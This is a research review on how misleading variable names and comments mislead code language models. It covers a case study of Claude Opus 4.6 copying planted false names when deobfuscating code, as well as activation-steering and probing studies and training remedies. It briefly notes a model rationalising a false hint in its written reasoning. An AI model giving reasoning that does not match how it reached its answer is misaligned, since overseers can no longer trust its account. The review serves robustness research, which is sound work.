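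Guzmán Lorenzo used two programs, each a little over 100 lines long. One draws a network by simulating forces that push nodes apart and pull linked nodes together like springs, with damping to slow the movement. The other finds a route across a grid. Guzmán Lorenzo falsified names before scrambling the code, so that correct decoding would recover a false name. In the first program, `repulsion` became `attraction` and `damping` became `amplification`. The main experiments consisted of 192 automated runs, all but nine on Opus 4.6, with most conditions repeated three to six times.

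When asked to deobfuscate the code, the model put false names into its version in every baseline run, eight on the first program and five on the second. Light scrambling was enough to cause this. Under the heaviest scrambling, `attraction` still appeared in all six runs but `amplification` appeared in none, probably because the scrambling tool had split that name into fragments.

The false names often didn't seem to mislead the model about what the code did. In 15 of the 17 runs he examined for this on the first program, the model used a false name in the code but described the operation correctly in the same response. For instance, the comment "Repulsion force strength" appeared beside the name `attraction`.

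#### Changing the request

Guzmán Lorenzo then asked the model to check the names. One prompt told it to verify that each name matched the mathematics, and another warned that the table might contain adversarial names. The false names appeared in all 12 runs, nine of which included an instruction to verify and three of which used the plain request. The model spent longer on the verification prompts, about 53 seconds compared with 37.

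Nine runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the instructions. If the instructions prevented copying one time in four, the model would still copy in all nine runs about 8% of the time.

Changing the task had a much larger effect. For each word, the table shows how many of five runs on the first program had it in the code.

| Request | `attraction` (false) | `amplification` (false) | `repulsion` (true) |
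|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 0 | 5 |

When asked for a fresh implementation of the route-finding program, the model dropped the false names in all five runs. The new versions kept the formulas and numerical settings that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, so the model had not simply written a different program.

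The model may not have copied the one remaining `attraction`. The scoring searched the model's code for the word, and the springs in this kind of simulation do exert an attractive force.

#### What the case study says about cause

These results suggest that the model could follow the logic, since it described the operations correctly and supplied the right names when the request changed. But it may have done so partly by recognising two standard algorithms, which is easier than tracing an unfamiliar program.

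The model kept even implausible names. When Guzmán Lorenzo replaced `repulsion` with `combustion`, which has nothing to do with the operation, the model kept `combustion` in all five runs. It also kept `invoice`, the name for an estimate of distance in the second program, in all five. If the model had checked each name against the logic, it should have rejected these names before more plausible ones.

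Names from a recognisable field could have the opposite effect. When engineering terms replaced all the names in the first program, the model restored the correct ones in all five runs, but finance terms gave mixed results. Guzmán Lorenzo conjectures that the model judges the decoded names as a set, discarding them if they clearly belong to another subject and otherwise keeping them, much as a translator preserves the wording of a source. He presents this as a description of behaviour, not an established mechanism.

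On readable code, the model corrected the false names by following the signs in the formulas and the structure of the data. It also dismissed false comments as irrelevant text. These were single exploratory runs, and the model did worse in a small follow-up. Guzmán Lorenzo gave a fresh copy of the model the restored code, with its false names and correct comments, and asked it to verify the names. It noticed a problem in two of three runs and fully corrected the code in none. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had the same results.

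The evidence has other weaknesses. One person designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the 15 matching descriptions by hand, knowing which names were false. He also declares a conflict of interest, since he runs a website whose code uses this kind of protection. The samples were too small for formal statistics, and he tested only one family of models. However, he published the raw outputs. Haiku 4.5 also independently checked 20 responses for false names, and its results matched the automatic scoring on 17. In the other three, it found copied false names that the scoring had missed.

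A correct comment is imperfect evidence of how a model arrived at the code beside it. Models can adjust their written reasoning to fit a conclusion, as Qwen2.5-72B did when it rationalised a false hint.

### When copying a name is an error

A request to deobfuscate code can mean "recover what the programmer wrote". In that case, the decoded names are the best available record of the original, and replacing them with better ones would be less faithful. An ordinary decoding program would restore `attraction` too. Changing a name can also break the code if something outside the file uses the original name.

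This defence is weaker when the prompt includes an instruction to verify each name against the mathematics. The model could have followed that instruction by correcting the names, or by keeping them and saying they were false. A comment that describes repulsion beside the word `attraction` does neither, so the reader has to notice the contradiction.

The harm from repeating a misleading name depends on how the output is used. If a player in an open-source game called its opponent's function `tit_for_tat`, noted that it always defects, and then defected, repeating the name would not hurt the player. But if the player passed only a list of function names to another program, that program would receive a false description. The copying in the case study is therefore not directly comparable to a wrong output prediction, where the name has changed the model's conclusion about what the code does.

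### Recovering names from scrambled code

In the reverse task, a model sees code without useful names for the program's own parts and has to supply them. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models, from the Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek families, on methods from 51 Java projects in which obfuscators had replaced names with meaningless ones. The models first had to detect which names had been changed, and then propose replacements.

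The models were good at detecting misleading names, with a best F1 score of 91.56%. F1 penalises both missed names and false alarms. Class names were the hardest to detect, with an average F1 of 48.48%. The models restored the exact original names much less often, at best 16.42% of the time overall and 32.93% for fields, which store an object's data.

Counting only exactly recovered names understates what the models inferred. In one example, the obfuscator had assigned the name `g` to a method that checks whether a file can be read and logs an error if the check fails. Qwen proposed `isReadable`, the original name, and recovered two other names exactly. It also proposed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, which are sensible but count as failures. People would often fail this test too, because two people seldom choose the same term for the same thing, according to an experiment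 that Avidan and Feitelson cite.

The obfuscators leave the names of external libraries readable, so this result does not show that the models infer names from logic alone. The method `g` calls `canRead` and `isDirectory` on an object of type `File`, which strongly suggests the name `isReadable`. The obfuscators do scramble names in the surrounding project, and giving the models more of that project did not always help. The models recovered names less well in larger methods, and rearranging the order of execution reduced their performance more than encrypting the strings did.

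The experiment shows that models can often infer a plausible name from calls and structure when the original is missing. Opus 4.6 did something similar when it wrote new code. Neither result shows how a model weighs a misleading name.

### Changing a model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read these numbers to check whether the model has some information, and change them to check whether that information affects its answer. The main experiments below use models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they do not show what happens inside the leading models of 2026.

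Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied why five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters predict types incorrectly. They started with Python and TypeScript programs in which a model correctly predicted a variable's type. They then made random edits that should not matter, such as renaming a variable or a type, until the prediction became wrong. In one 70-line program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed a model's prediction from the correct type, `dict`, to a made-up one, `Repository`.

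Either the models had only ever relied on surface features of the text, or they had a sound method of predicting types that the edits stopped them from using. To distinguish these, the researchers recorded the activations for the original programs and for the edited ones, and calculated the average difference at each layer:

`v = average of (activations on the original − activations on the edited program)`

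They then used activation steering, adding `v` to the model's activations while it processed new edited programs that it had got wrong. Steering adds no information about the particular program, so it should help only if the model can already work out the answer.

When all kinds of edits were included, steering corrected 50 to 60% of the TypeScript errors. Differences calculated from Python programs worked nearly as well on TypeScript, and vice versa, which suggests that `v` does not simply encode a particular answer. Showing a model two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a sound method that sometimes fails to activate.

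That conclusion is much weaker for renamed variables than for renamed types. The 2024 version of the paper gives exact figures for two StarCoderBase models, along with a control in which the researchers added random numbers instead of `v`. The table shows the share of errors that `v` and the random numbers each corrected.

| Names changed | Language | 1B model, steering / random | 7B model, steering / random |
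|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Python | 90% / 10% | 84% / 7% |
| Types | TypeScript | 75% / 11% | 69% / 7% |
| Variables | Python | 24% / 17% | 20% / 11% |
| Variables | TypeScript | 29% / 26% | 26% / 9% |

With variables renamed, steering left at least 70% of the errors in place, and for the smaller model on TypeScript it was barely better than random numbers. Those models may have needed the variable's name to predict its type, which is the first of the two explanations. Some of the errors were also valid answers. In the 2025 version, steering worked worst where the model predicted a valid type other than the expected one, such as the general `dict` instead of the more specific `Config`.

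The new names were arbitrary, so the experiment tests the effect of losing a useful name, not of seeing a misleading one. The researchers kept editing each program until the model failed and discarded those on which it never did, so the results don't measure how often renaming causes mistakes. This helps explain why the results differ so much from those of Shen and colleagues' type test, in which changing one name had little consistent effect.

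### Tracking which value a variable holds

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only to report which value a variable holds. Each program had 17 lines: 16 assignments and a last line asking for one variable's value. A shortened program in the same style is:

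```text
k=2
j=k
b=j
w=j
#w:
```

The answer is 2, because `w` takes its value from `j`, which takes it from `k`. The line about `b` is a distraction.

At first the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut, answering with the number on the first or second line, and reached 56% accuracy. Much later it learned to follow the chain of assignments, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

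To test how the model did this, the researchers ran it on two programs that differed in one respect, then copied part of its activations from one run to the other. If the copied part holds the value 8 and the part it replaces held 2, the model should answer as if the value were 8. They found separate parts of the activations for values and for variable names. Swapping the values had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping the names in 87%.

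So the transformer architecture lets a model learn to use names purely as labels, without relying on what they mean. But all the names in this study were single letters with no meaning, unlike most names in the code that large language models learn from.

The finished model still used its early shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and it followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail. If larger models develop in the same way, they could keep a habit of trusting names even after learning a sound method of tracing code. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

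They also summarise evidence that ordinary language models track variables. One earlier study traced the retrieval of variables' values in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one other component. Another found that every sufficiently large model in two families attached a kind of internal tag to things that belong together.

#### What a variable is for

Knowing a variable's value is different from knowing its job in the program. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) examines eleven such jobs, or roles, in five models, including Qwen3.5 9B. A "stepper" moves through predictable values, a "gatherer" accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value so far.

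The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise variables' roles from a model's activations. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a variable with a given role above one without it, so guessing would give 50%. The probes scored about 91%. On a subset of the test programs, replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. The same change lowered the score of a classifier that saw only the name from 60% to 49%.

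The activations therefore contain information, independent of a variable's name, about what the variable does. Some of it may still come from the other names and the comments, which stayed in place. The probes were also less reliable when the researchers changed the code so that the variable lost its role. They usually scored the edited version lower than the original, but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

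A model can have this information without using it. Vasson and colleagues tried to remove a role from the code that models wrote by deleting the associated activations. In Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, but the program passed its tests in only 15 of those. Across the models tested this way, the deletions did not remove the role and leave a working program clearly more often than random interventions did.

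Tests with neutral names cannot show what happens when a variable's name conflicts with its role. Suppose a variable called `count` keeps the largest value seen so far, a role known as a most-wanted holder. If a probe classified the variable as a most-wanted holder but the model's answer treated it as a count, the model would probably have worked out the logic and then followed the name. If the probe also classified it as a count, the false name would have affected how the model read the code.

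## Attempts to reduce the effect by prompting, rewriting and training

A warning in the prompt might be enough for a model that can trace a program but relies too much on the names in it. A model that can't trace the program has to learn how, because a warning about the names gives it no other way to work out what the code does. Researchers have tried remedies for both problems, from adding a sentence to the prompt to training a model differently from the start.

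Most of the tests measure how well a model handles missing names, and few use false names. Face/Off's directional test showed that success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

### Warnings and worked examples

Shen and colleagues tried two additions to prompts for summarising code. In one, they included worked examples with altered names and correct summaries. In the other, they told the model that the names might have changed, asked it to replace them with neutral names before answering, and showed it how. They also tried the two together.

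The prompt additions barely changed the scores on ordinary code. They raised several of the scores on code with borrowed names but did not close the gap. Without them, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 18.75 with the original names, 14.97 with neutral names and 12.76 with borrowed names. With the best prompt, its score on borrowed names stayed below 14.97, so the prompt recovered less than 2.2 of the 6 points lost. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, it recovered less than 1.4 of the 5.4 points lost.

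A model that followed the renaming instruction perfectly would in effect have been summarising code with neutral names, so it should have scored about as well as it did on such code. Both models scored lower. They may have renamed the code incompletely, or the false names they had already read may still have influenced them.

Worked examples with no altered names helped even less. Two examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching descriptions to programs from 69.2% to 78.3% with the original names, but only from 56.3% to 57.2% with borrowed names. The examples seem to have taught the model the task without making names less likely to mislead it.

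Prompting had mixed results. Telling GPT-4o to ignore comments made almost no difference when it had to predict an output immediately. Step-by-step prompting recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, probably because it let the model trace the program. The models Thornton used as security reviewers missed fewer flaws when he told them not to trust comments, but the comments had hardly affected them in the first place. Claude Opus 4.6 kept copying false names even when Guzmán Lorenzo told it to check them.

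### Removing the words before the model reads them

A simple program can delete every comment in a file, so this remedy doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. It also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the code is short and complete. The judges that Jiang and colleagues tested lost an average of 1 point of accuracy without the comments. The loss would be larger where a comment describes code that the model can't see. Deleting comments also leaves misleading print statements in place. In CodeCrash, these did about as much harm as misleading comments when models answered directly.

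Replacing names with neutral ones is a harder choice, because it removes the honest names as well as the false ones. In Face/Off's matching task, neutralising every name would have lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 8.5 points on honestly named programs and raised it by about 11.8 on falsely named ones. It would therefore improve the overall score only if more than about 42% of the programs had false names, which is plausible for code from an adversary but not for an ordinary codebase.

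The calculation comes out differently for other tasks. When GPT-4o-mini had to choose between the true description and the donor's, neutral names did not lower its score and would have removed the 23-point loss caused by misleading names. In the output-prediction experiment by Le, Pham and colleagues, the four models did better on average on contest programs with misleading names than with neutral ones, so neutralising even misleading names would have been a mistake.

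Neutral names also hide mistakes such as an `add` function that subtracts, because a reviewer who sees `func0` has no reason to object. Shen and colleagues conclude that their results don't show that neutral renaming is a generally useful safeguard.

#### Restoring scrambled code

When code already has meaningless names, a user might ask a model to restore readable ones before starting the main task. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested whether this helps. They had seven models translate short C++, Go, Java and JavaScript programs into Python, and ran tests on the translations. They also made protected versions of each program using five methods, including neutral names, random names and useless code. The same model restored and translated each program.

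| Model | Ordinary code | Protected code | Protected code, restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |

Restoring the code before translating it lowered accuracy for six of the seven models. It also lowered accuracy when renaming was the only protection. On Java programs with neutral names, the models averaged 58.2% when translating directly and 54.0% when restoring the code first.

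Having a model restore altered code can introduce bugs. In one Java example, a model asked to tidy up a loop also changed where the loop ended, so the program skipped the last item. Restoration helped in other cases. For example, GPT-4.1 mistranslated a binary search whose variables `low`, `high` and `mid` had been renamed `a`, `b` and `c`, but translated it correctly once the names were restored.

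For GPT-4.1, restoration repaired 69.8% of the translations that protection had broken, but broke 8.4% of those that were still correct. Wen and colleagues subtract 8.4 from 69.8 and count the result as a large net benefit, but the percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. If 90 of 100 protected programs translate correctly without restoration, restoring all of them would break about 8 of the 90 and repair about 7 of the other 10, leaving slightly fewer correct translations. To avoid this problem, the researchers suggest translating the protected code directly, testing the result, and restoring the code only if the test fails.

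The study covers only missing names, short programs, and models from 2025 or earlier. Translation may also depend less on names than other tasks do, since a model can translate code line by line without knowing its purpose. Restoring names also carries a risk, because the model has to guess them and a wrong guess replaces a missing name with a misleading one.

### Fine-tuning on renamed code

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to summarise code, using three versions of the training data: the original programs, the same programs with neutral names, and an equal mixture of the two. The table shows scores for the summaries' overlap with a reference description.

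| Model | Names in the training data | Tested on original names | Tested on neutral names | Tested on borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Neutral | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
| CodeBERT | Neutral | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
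| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Neutral | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training CodeT5 on neutral names raised its score under borrowed names from 11.69 to 14.95, but lowered its score on ordinary code from 22.64 to 20.85. Training on the mixture preserved its performance on ordinary code and worked as well as neutral-name training when names were missing, but raised its score under borrowed names by only 0.65 points.

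The mixed data probably taught the models to rely on names when they are ordinary words and on the rest of the code when they are placeholders. A false name looks like any other ordinary word, so the models rely on it too. Fine-tuning only on neutral names did not reinforce this reliance, but the models had presumably learned it earlier and kept some of it, since CodeT5 still scored about 6 points lower with borrowed names than with the original ones.

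Training CodeT5 on neutral names raised its score by 3.26 points on programs with false names and lowered it by 1.79 on programs with accurate names. The average score would therefore improve only if more than about 35% of the programs had false names, so whether the training is worthwhile again depends on where the code comes from. Part of the gain may come from the word-overlap scoring, since a model that stops repeating names will avoid some wrong words.

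Shen and colleagues did not train directly on names taken from other programs, because choosing those programs at random does not define a stable set of training examples. The names could come from any program, and a model might learn to recognise one kind of mismatch without learning to handle the rest. Their results therefore do not show whether training on code with false names would work better than training on code with missing names.

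#### When ordinary fine-tuning makes things worse

Fine-tuning on ordinary code can increase a model's dependence on names. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), Chen, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to summarise Python functions, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. A language model graded the summaries from 0 to 4. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score from 2.78 to 2.83 on the original code, but lowered it from 2.71 to 2.40 on the same code with its names replaced by random ones.

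Shortcut learning would predict this. If descriptive names in the training data nearly always match the summaries, a model can improve its training score by relying more on the names.

#### Adversarial training and smoothing

In adversarial training, an older technique, researchers looked for changes to programs, often to their identifiers, that made a small code model fail. They then added the altered programs to the training data and retrained the model. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) describes adding altered examples as the typical approach, and proposes a method that needs no further training. The method smooths a model's decision boundaries, so that small changes to identifiers are less likely to change its answer, and reports how large a change the model is guaranteed to withstand.

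Both approaches are suited to defending against attacks that make small changes to try to flip a model's answer. Giving a whole program false names is a much larger change, and the names may all suggest the same wrong reading of the code.

### Changing how models learn code from the start

A remedy could also begin in pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. For *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 55 million programs in seven languages and paired each with a version that had placeholders such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_0` instead of names. They trained models from scratch to translate between the two versions in both directions. A model has to work out from the remaining code what each part does to restore sensible names, and it has to identify which names refer to the same thing to replace them with placeholders.

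For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes in the usual way, with additional ordinary code in place of the scrambled code. They trained every model on about 272 billion tokens. The researchers replaced at most 90% of the names of each kind, so that some clues remained. In about a quarter of the examples, they also scrambled the names of imported libraries, which breaks the program but might teach the model what the libraries do.

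The table shows results for the largest models, which had 2.8 billion parameters. ReCode contains programming problems with changes that should not affect the answer, and Multipl-E contains ordinary problems in several programming languages. The last column shows results for the ordinary model after 8 billion more tokens of translation training.

| Test (first attempts that passed) | Ordinary pretraining | ObscuraCoder | Ordinary pretraining, then translation |
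|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode, changed layout | 34.70% | 45.29% | 35.65% |
| ReCode, changed syntax | 26.20% | 35.97% | 26.86% |
| ReCode, changed function names | 14.72% | 20.11% | 15.85% |
| Multipl-E | 16.70% | 23.55% | 17.92% |

ObscuraCoder's ReCode scores rose by 31% to 37% in relative terms on the altered problems and by 41% on the ordinary ones. A model that had simply become better at writing code would show much the same pattern, so these gains don't show that ObscuraCoder became less sensitive to names in particular.

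Adding the translation task after ordinary pretraining brought little benefit. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that models need to see scrambled code early. But ObscuraCoder also saw far more scrambled code and translation pairs, about 88 billion tokens, which is 11 times as many as the model that began late. Fine-tuning helped the small models in Face/Off, which learned to summarise renamed code directly, so training that starts late can still improve performance on a specific task.

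Conventional models of similar size, trained on far more data, sometimes did better still. Phi-2, which Microsoft trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, solved 60% of the ReCode problems with changed layouts. The experiment does not show how scrambled code would affect a model trained on that much data, and ReCode does not test misleading names. Like mixed fine-tuning data, the translation task gives a model practice with missing names while the accurate names beside them remain reliable.

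#### Contrastive training

In contrastive training, a model learns to give similar internal representations to inputs that mean the same thing. For code, researchers can take a program P and make an equivalent version P′ by renaming its variables. A common training objective, called InfoNCE, is:

`loss = −log( exp(s(P, P′)/t) / Σ exp(s(P, Q)/t) )`

Here `s` measures how similar two representations are, `t` is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the sum covers P′ and a set of other programs Q. Suppose there is only one other program and `t` is 0.5. If P has a similarity of 0.9 to P′ and 0.1 to the other program, the loss is 0.18. If the similarities are swapped, it is 1.78. Training the model to reduce the loss therefore pushes it to represent P as more similar to P′, its renamed version, than to the other program.

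*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) compared two models trained in this way, both called ContraBERT, with the CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT models on which they are based. The training pairs involved renaming, reordering statements and adding useless code. Attacks that used the same changes succeeded substantially less often on the ContraBERT models.

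The result is harder to interpret because the task was to identify who had written a program, and a model can reasonably use a programmer's choice of names as evidence of authorship. The attacks also matched the training, so the result is weaker evidence about changes the models were not trained on.

The objective does not fully address false names. It draws together programs that behave alike under different names, but it separates programs that share names and behave differently only if such programs are among the Qs. A real tit-for-tat and the disguised defector would be a useful pair, but the model would seldom see one if the programs were chosen at random.

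*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) comes closer to filling this gap. The researchers fine-tuned a code-search model on queries and correct programs, with difficult wrong answers made by altering programs to match the queries. On new test examples, two kinds of attack stopped working, and the alterations made the programs look less relevant to the retrained model. But neither attack had been adapted to that model, so the test doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. The method also needs examples of the deception in advance.

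### Adding the program's structure

Another approach is to give a model a graph of the program as well as its text. The graph's points are parts of the program, and its links show how the code is nested, which instruction can follow which, and where each value goes. Renaming changes the labels but not the links.

Pretraining on some of this information, as was done for GraphCodeBERT, offers limited protection. In the Face/Off code-search test, borrowed names still cut GraphCodeBERT's score by about half, although CodeBERT, which was pretrained without the extra information, lost more.

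Chen and colleagues built a separate module called CGBridge, which turns a program's graph into 32 additional inputs for a language model. They trained the module and left the language model unchanged. With CGBridge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored 3.23 on the original code and 3.22 on the same code with random names. When they instead wrote the graph as text in the prompt, the score fell from 2.96 to 2.13. The longer prompt contained the same kind of information, but apparently not in a form the model could use.

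CGBridge's result does not extend directly to false names. The nodes in its graph contain pieces of source text, including identifiers, so a misleading name would also enter through the graph. Unlike a random string such as `fn_abc`, a name such as `compute_max` can mislead the module about what the function does. The grade also combined fluency with relevance and consistency, so a summary could earn some credit for its style.

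Kaouthar El Idrissi, Zulkoski and Hamdaqa (2026), in *PLMGH*, found a smaller benefit in a harder task. They trained systems to find vulnerable functions in two large C projects, then tested them on functions with the original names and with placeholders in their place. Some systems used a language model alone, either unchanged (frozen) or fine-tuned. Others passed the frozen model's output to a small network that works on graphs. The score measures how well a system ranks vulnerable functions above safe ones, and a random ranking would score about 46.

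| Language model | Frozen, original to neutral names | Fine-tuned, original to neutral names | Frozen with a graph network, original to neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 67.37 to 62.94 | 68.12 to 63.73 | 66.98 to 62.83 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 69.80 to 63.45 | 73.78 to 61.51 | 72.46 to 65.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 69.97 to 63.77 | 72.96 to 64.61 | 73.56 to 69.90 |

Every system lost accuracy. The graph network clearly reduced the drop only for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 6.2 points to 3.7. With StarCoder2, the graph system lost slightly more accuracy than the frozen model but was still more accurate. Kaouthar El Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters more than the choice of graph network, and their results support this.

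The results for the fine-tuned models are consistent with Chen and colleagues' evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model rely more on names. Fine-tuned StarCoder2 was the best system in the table on the original names and the worst on neutral ones. Each model was fine-tuned only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Training on execution and reasoning

An execution trace records what happens when a program runs, usually including the value of each variable after each step. For the disguised defector with the history `["C"]`, the trace would show `move` being set to `"D"` and the function returning `"D"`. A model trained to predict traces has to get these values right, whatever the function's name. Paul and colleagues list trace prediction among the established ways to teach models what code does, and Meta's Code World Model is a large recent example of a model trained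 this way.

Such training gives a model practice at predicting values from code, which it needs to do when names are misleading, but it does not necessarily teach the model to rely less on names. If nearly all the programs have accurate names, the names agree with the traces, and the model can use them to help predict the values. Replacing them with misleading names before training would remove this help. The correct values would not need to be recomputed, because a behaviour-preserving renaming does not change them.

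Reinforcement learning of reasoning works similarly. A model writes out its reasoning, and training strengthens the patterns that lead to correct answers. The reward penalises reliance on names only when it produces a wrong answer, which seldom happens on code with accurate names.

The CodeCrash results allow a rough comparison of models with and without reasoning training, because DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model. With step-by-step prompting, false comments lowered V3's accuracy by 17.7% in relative terms across both sets of programs. They lowered R1's accuracy by 2.7 points on the LiveCodeBench questions. The two drops are measured differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reasoning training helped.

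Some reasoning models still made errors because of false text. False hints badly misled OpenAI's o3-mini, and misleading names lowered the accuracy of the small reasoning models that Le and colleagues tested. Those small models made many mistakes even with the original names, and a model that often fails to follow what a program does may still rely on the names in it.

For the leading models of 2026, the evidence is indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 found almost as many security flaws with false assurances in the comments as without them, but it copied false names when it restored scrambled code. Neither experiment compared versions of the model with different training, so they don't show which part of its training led to these results.
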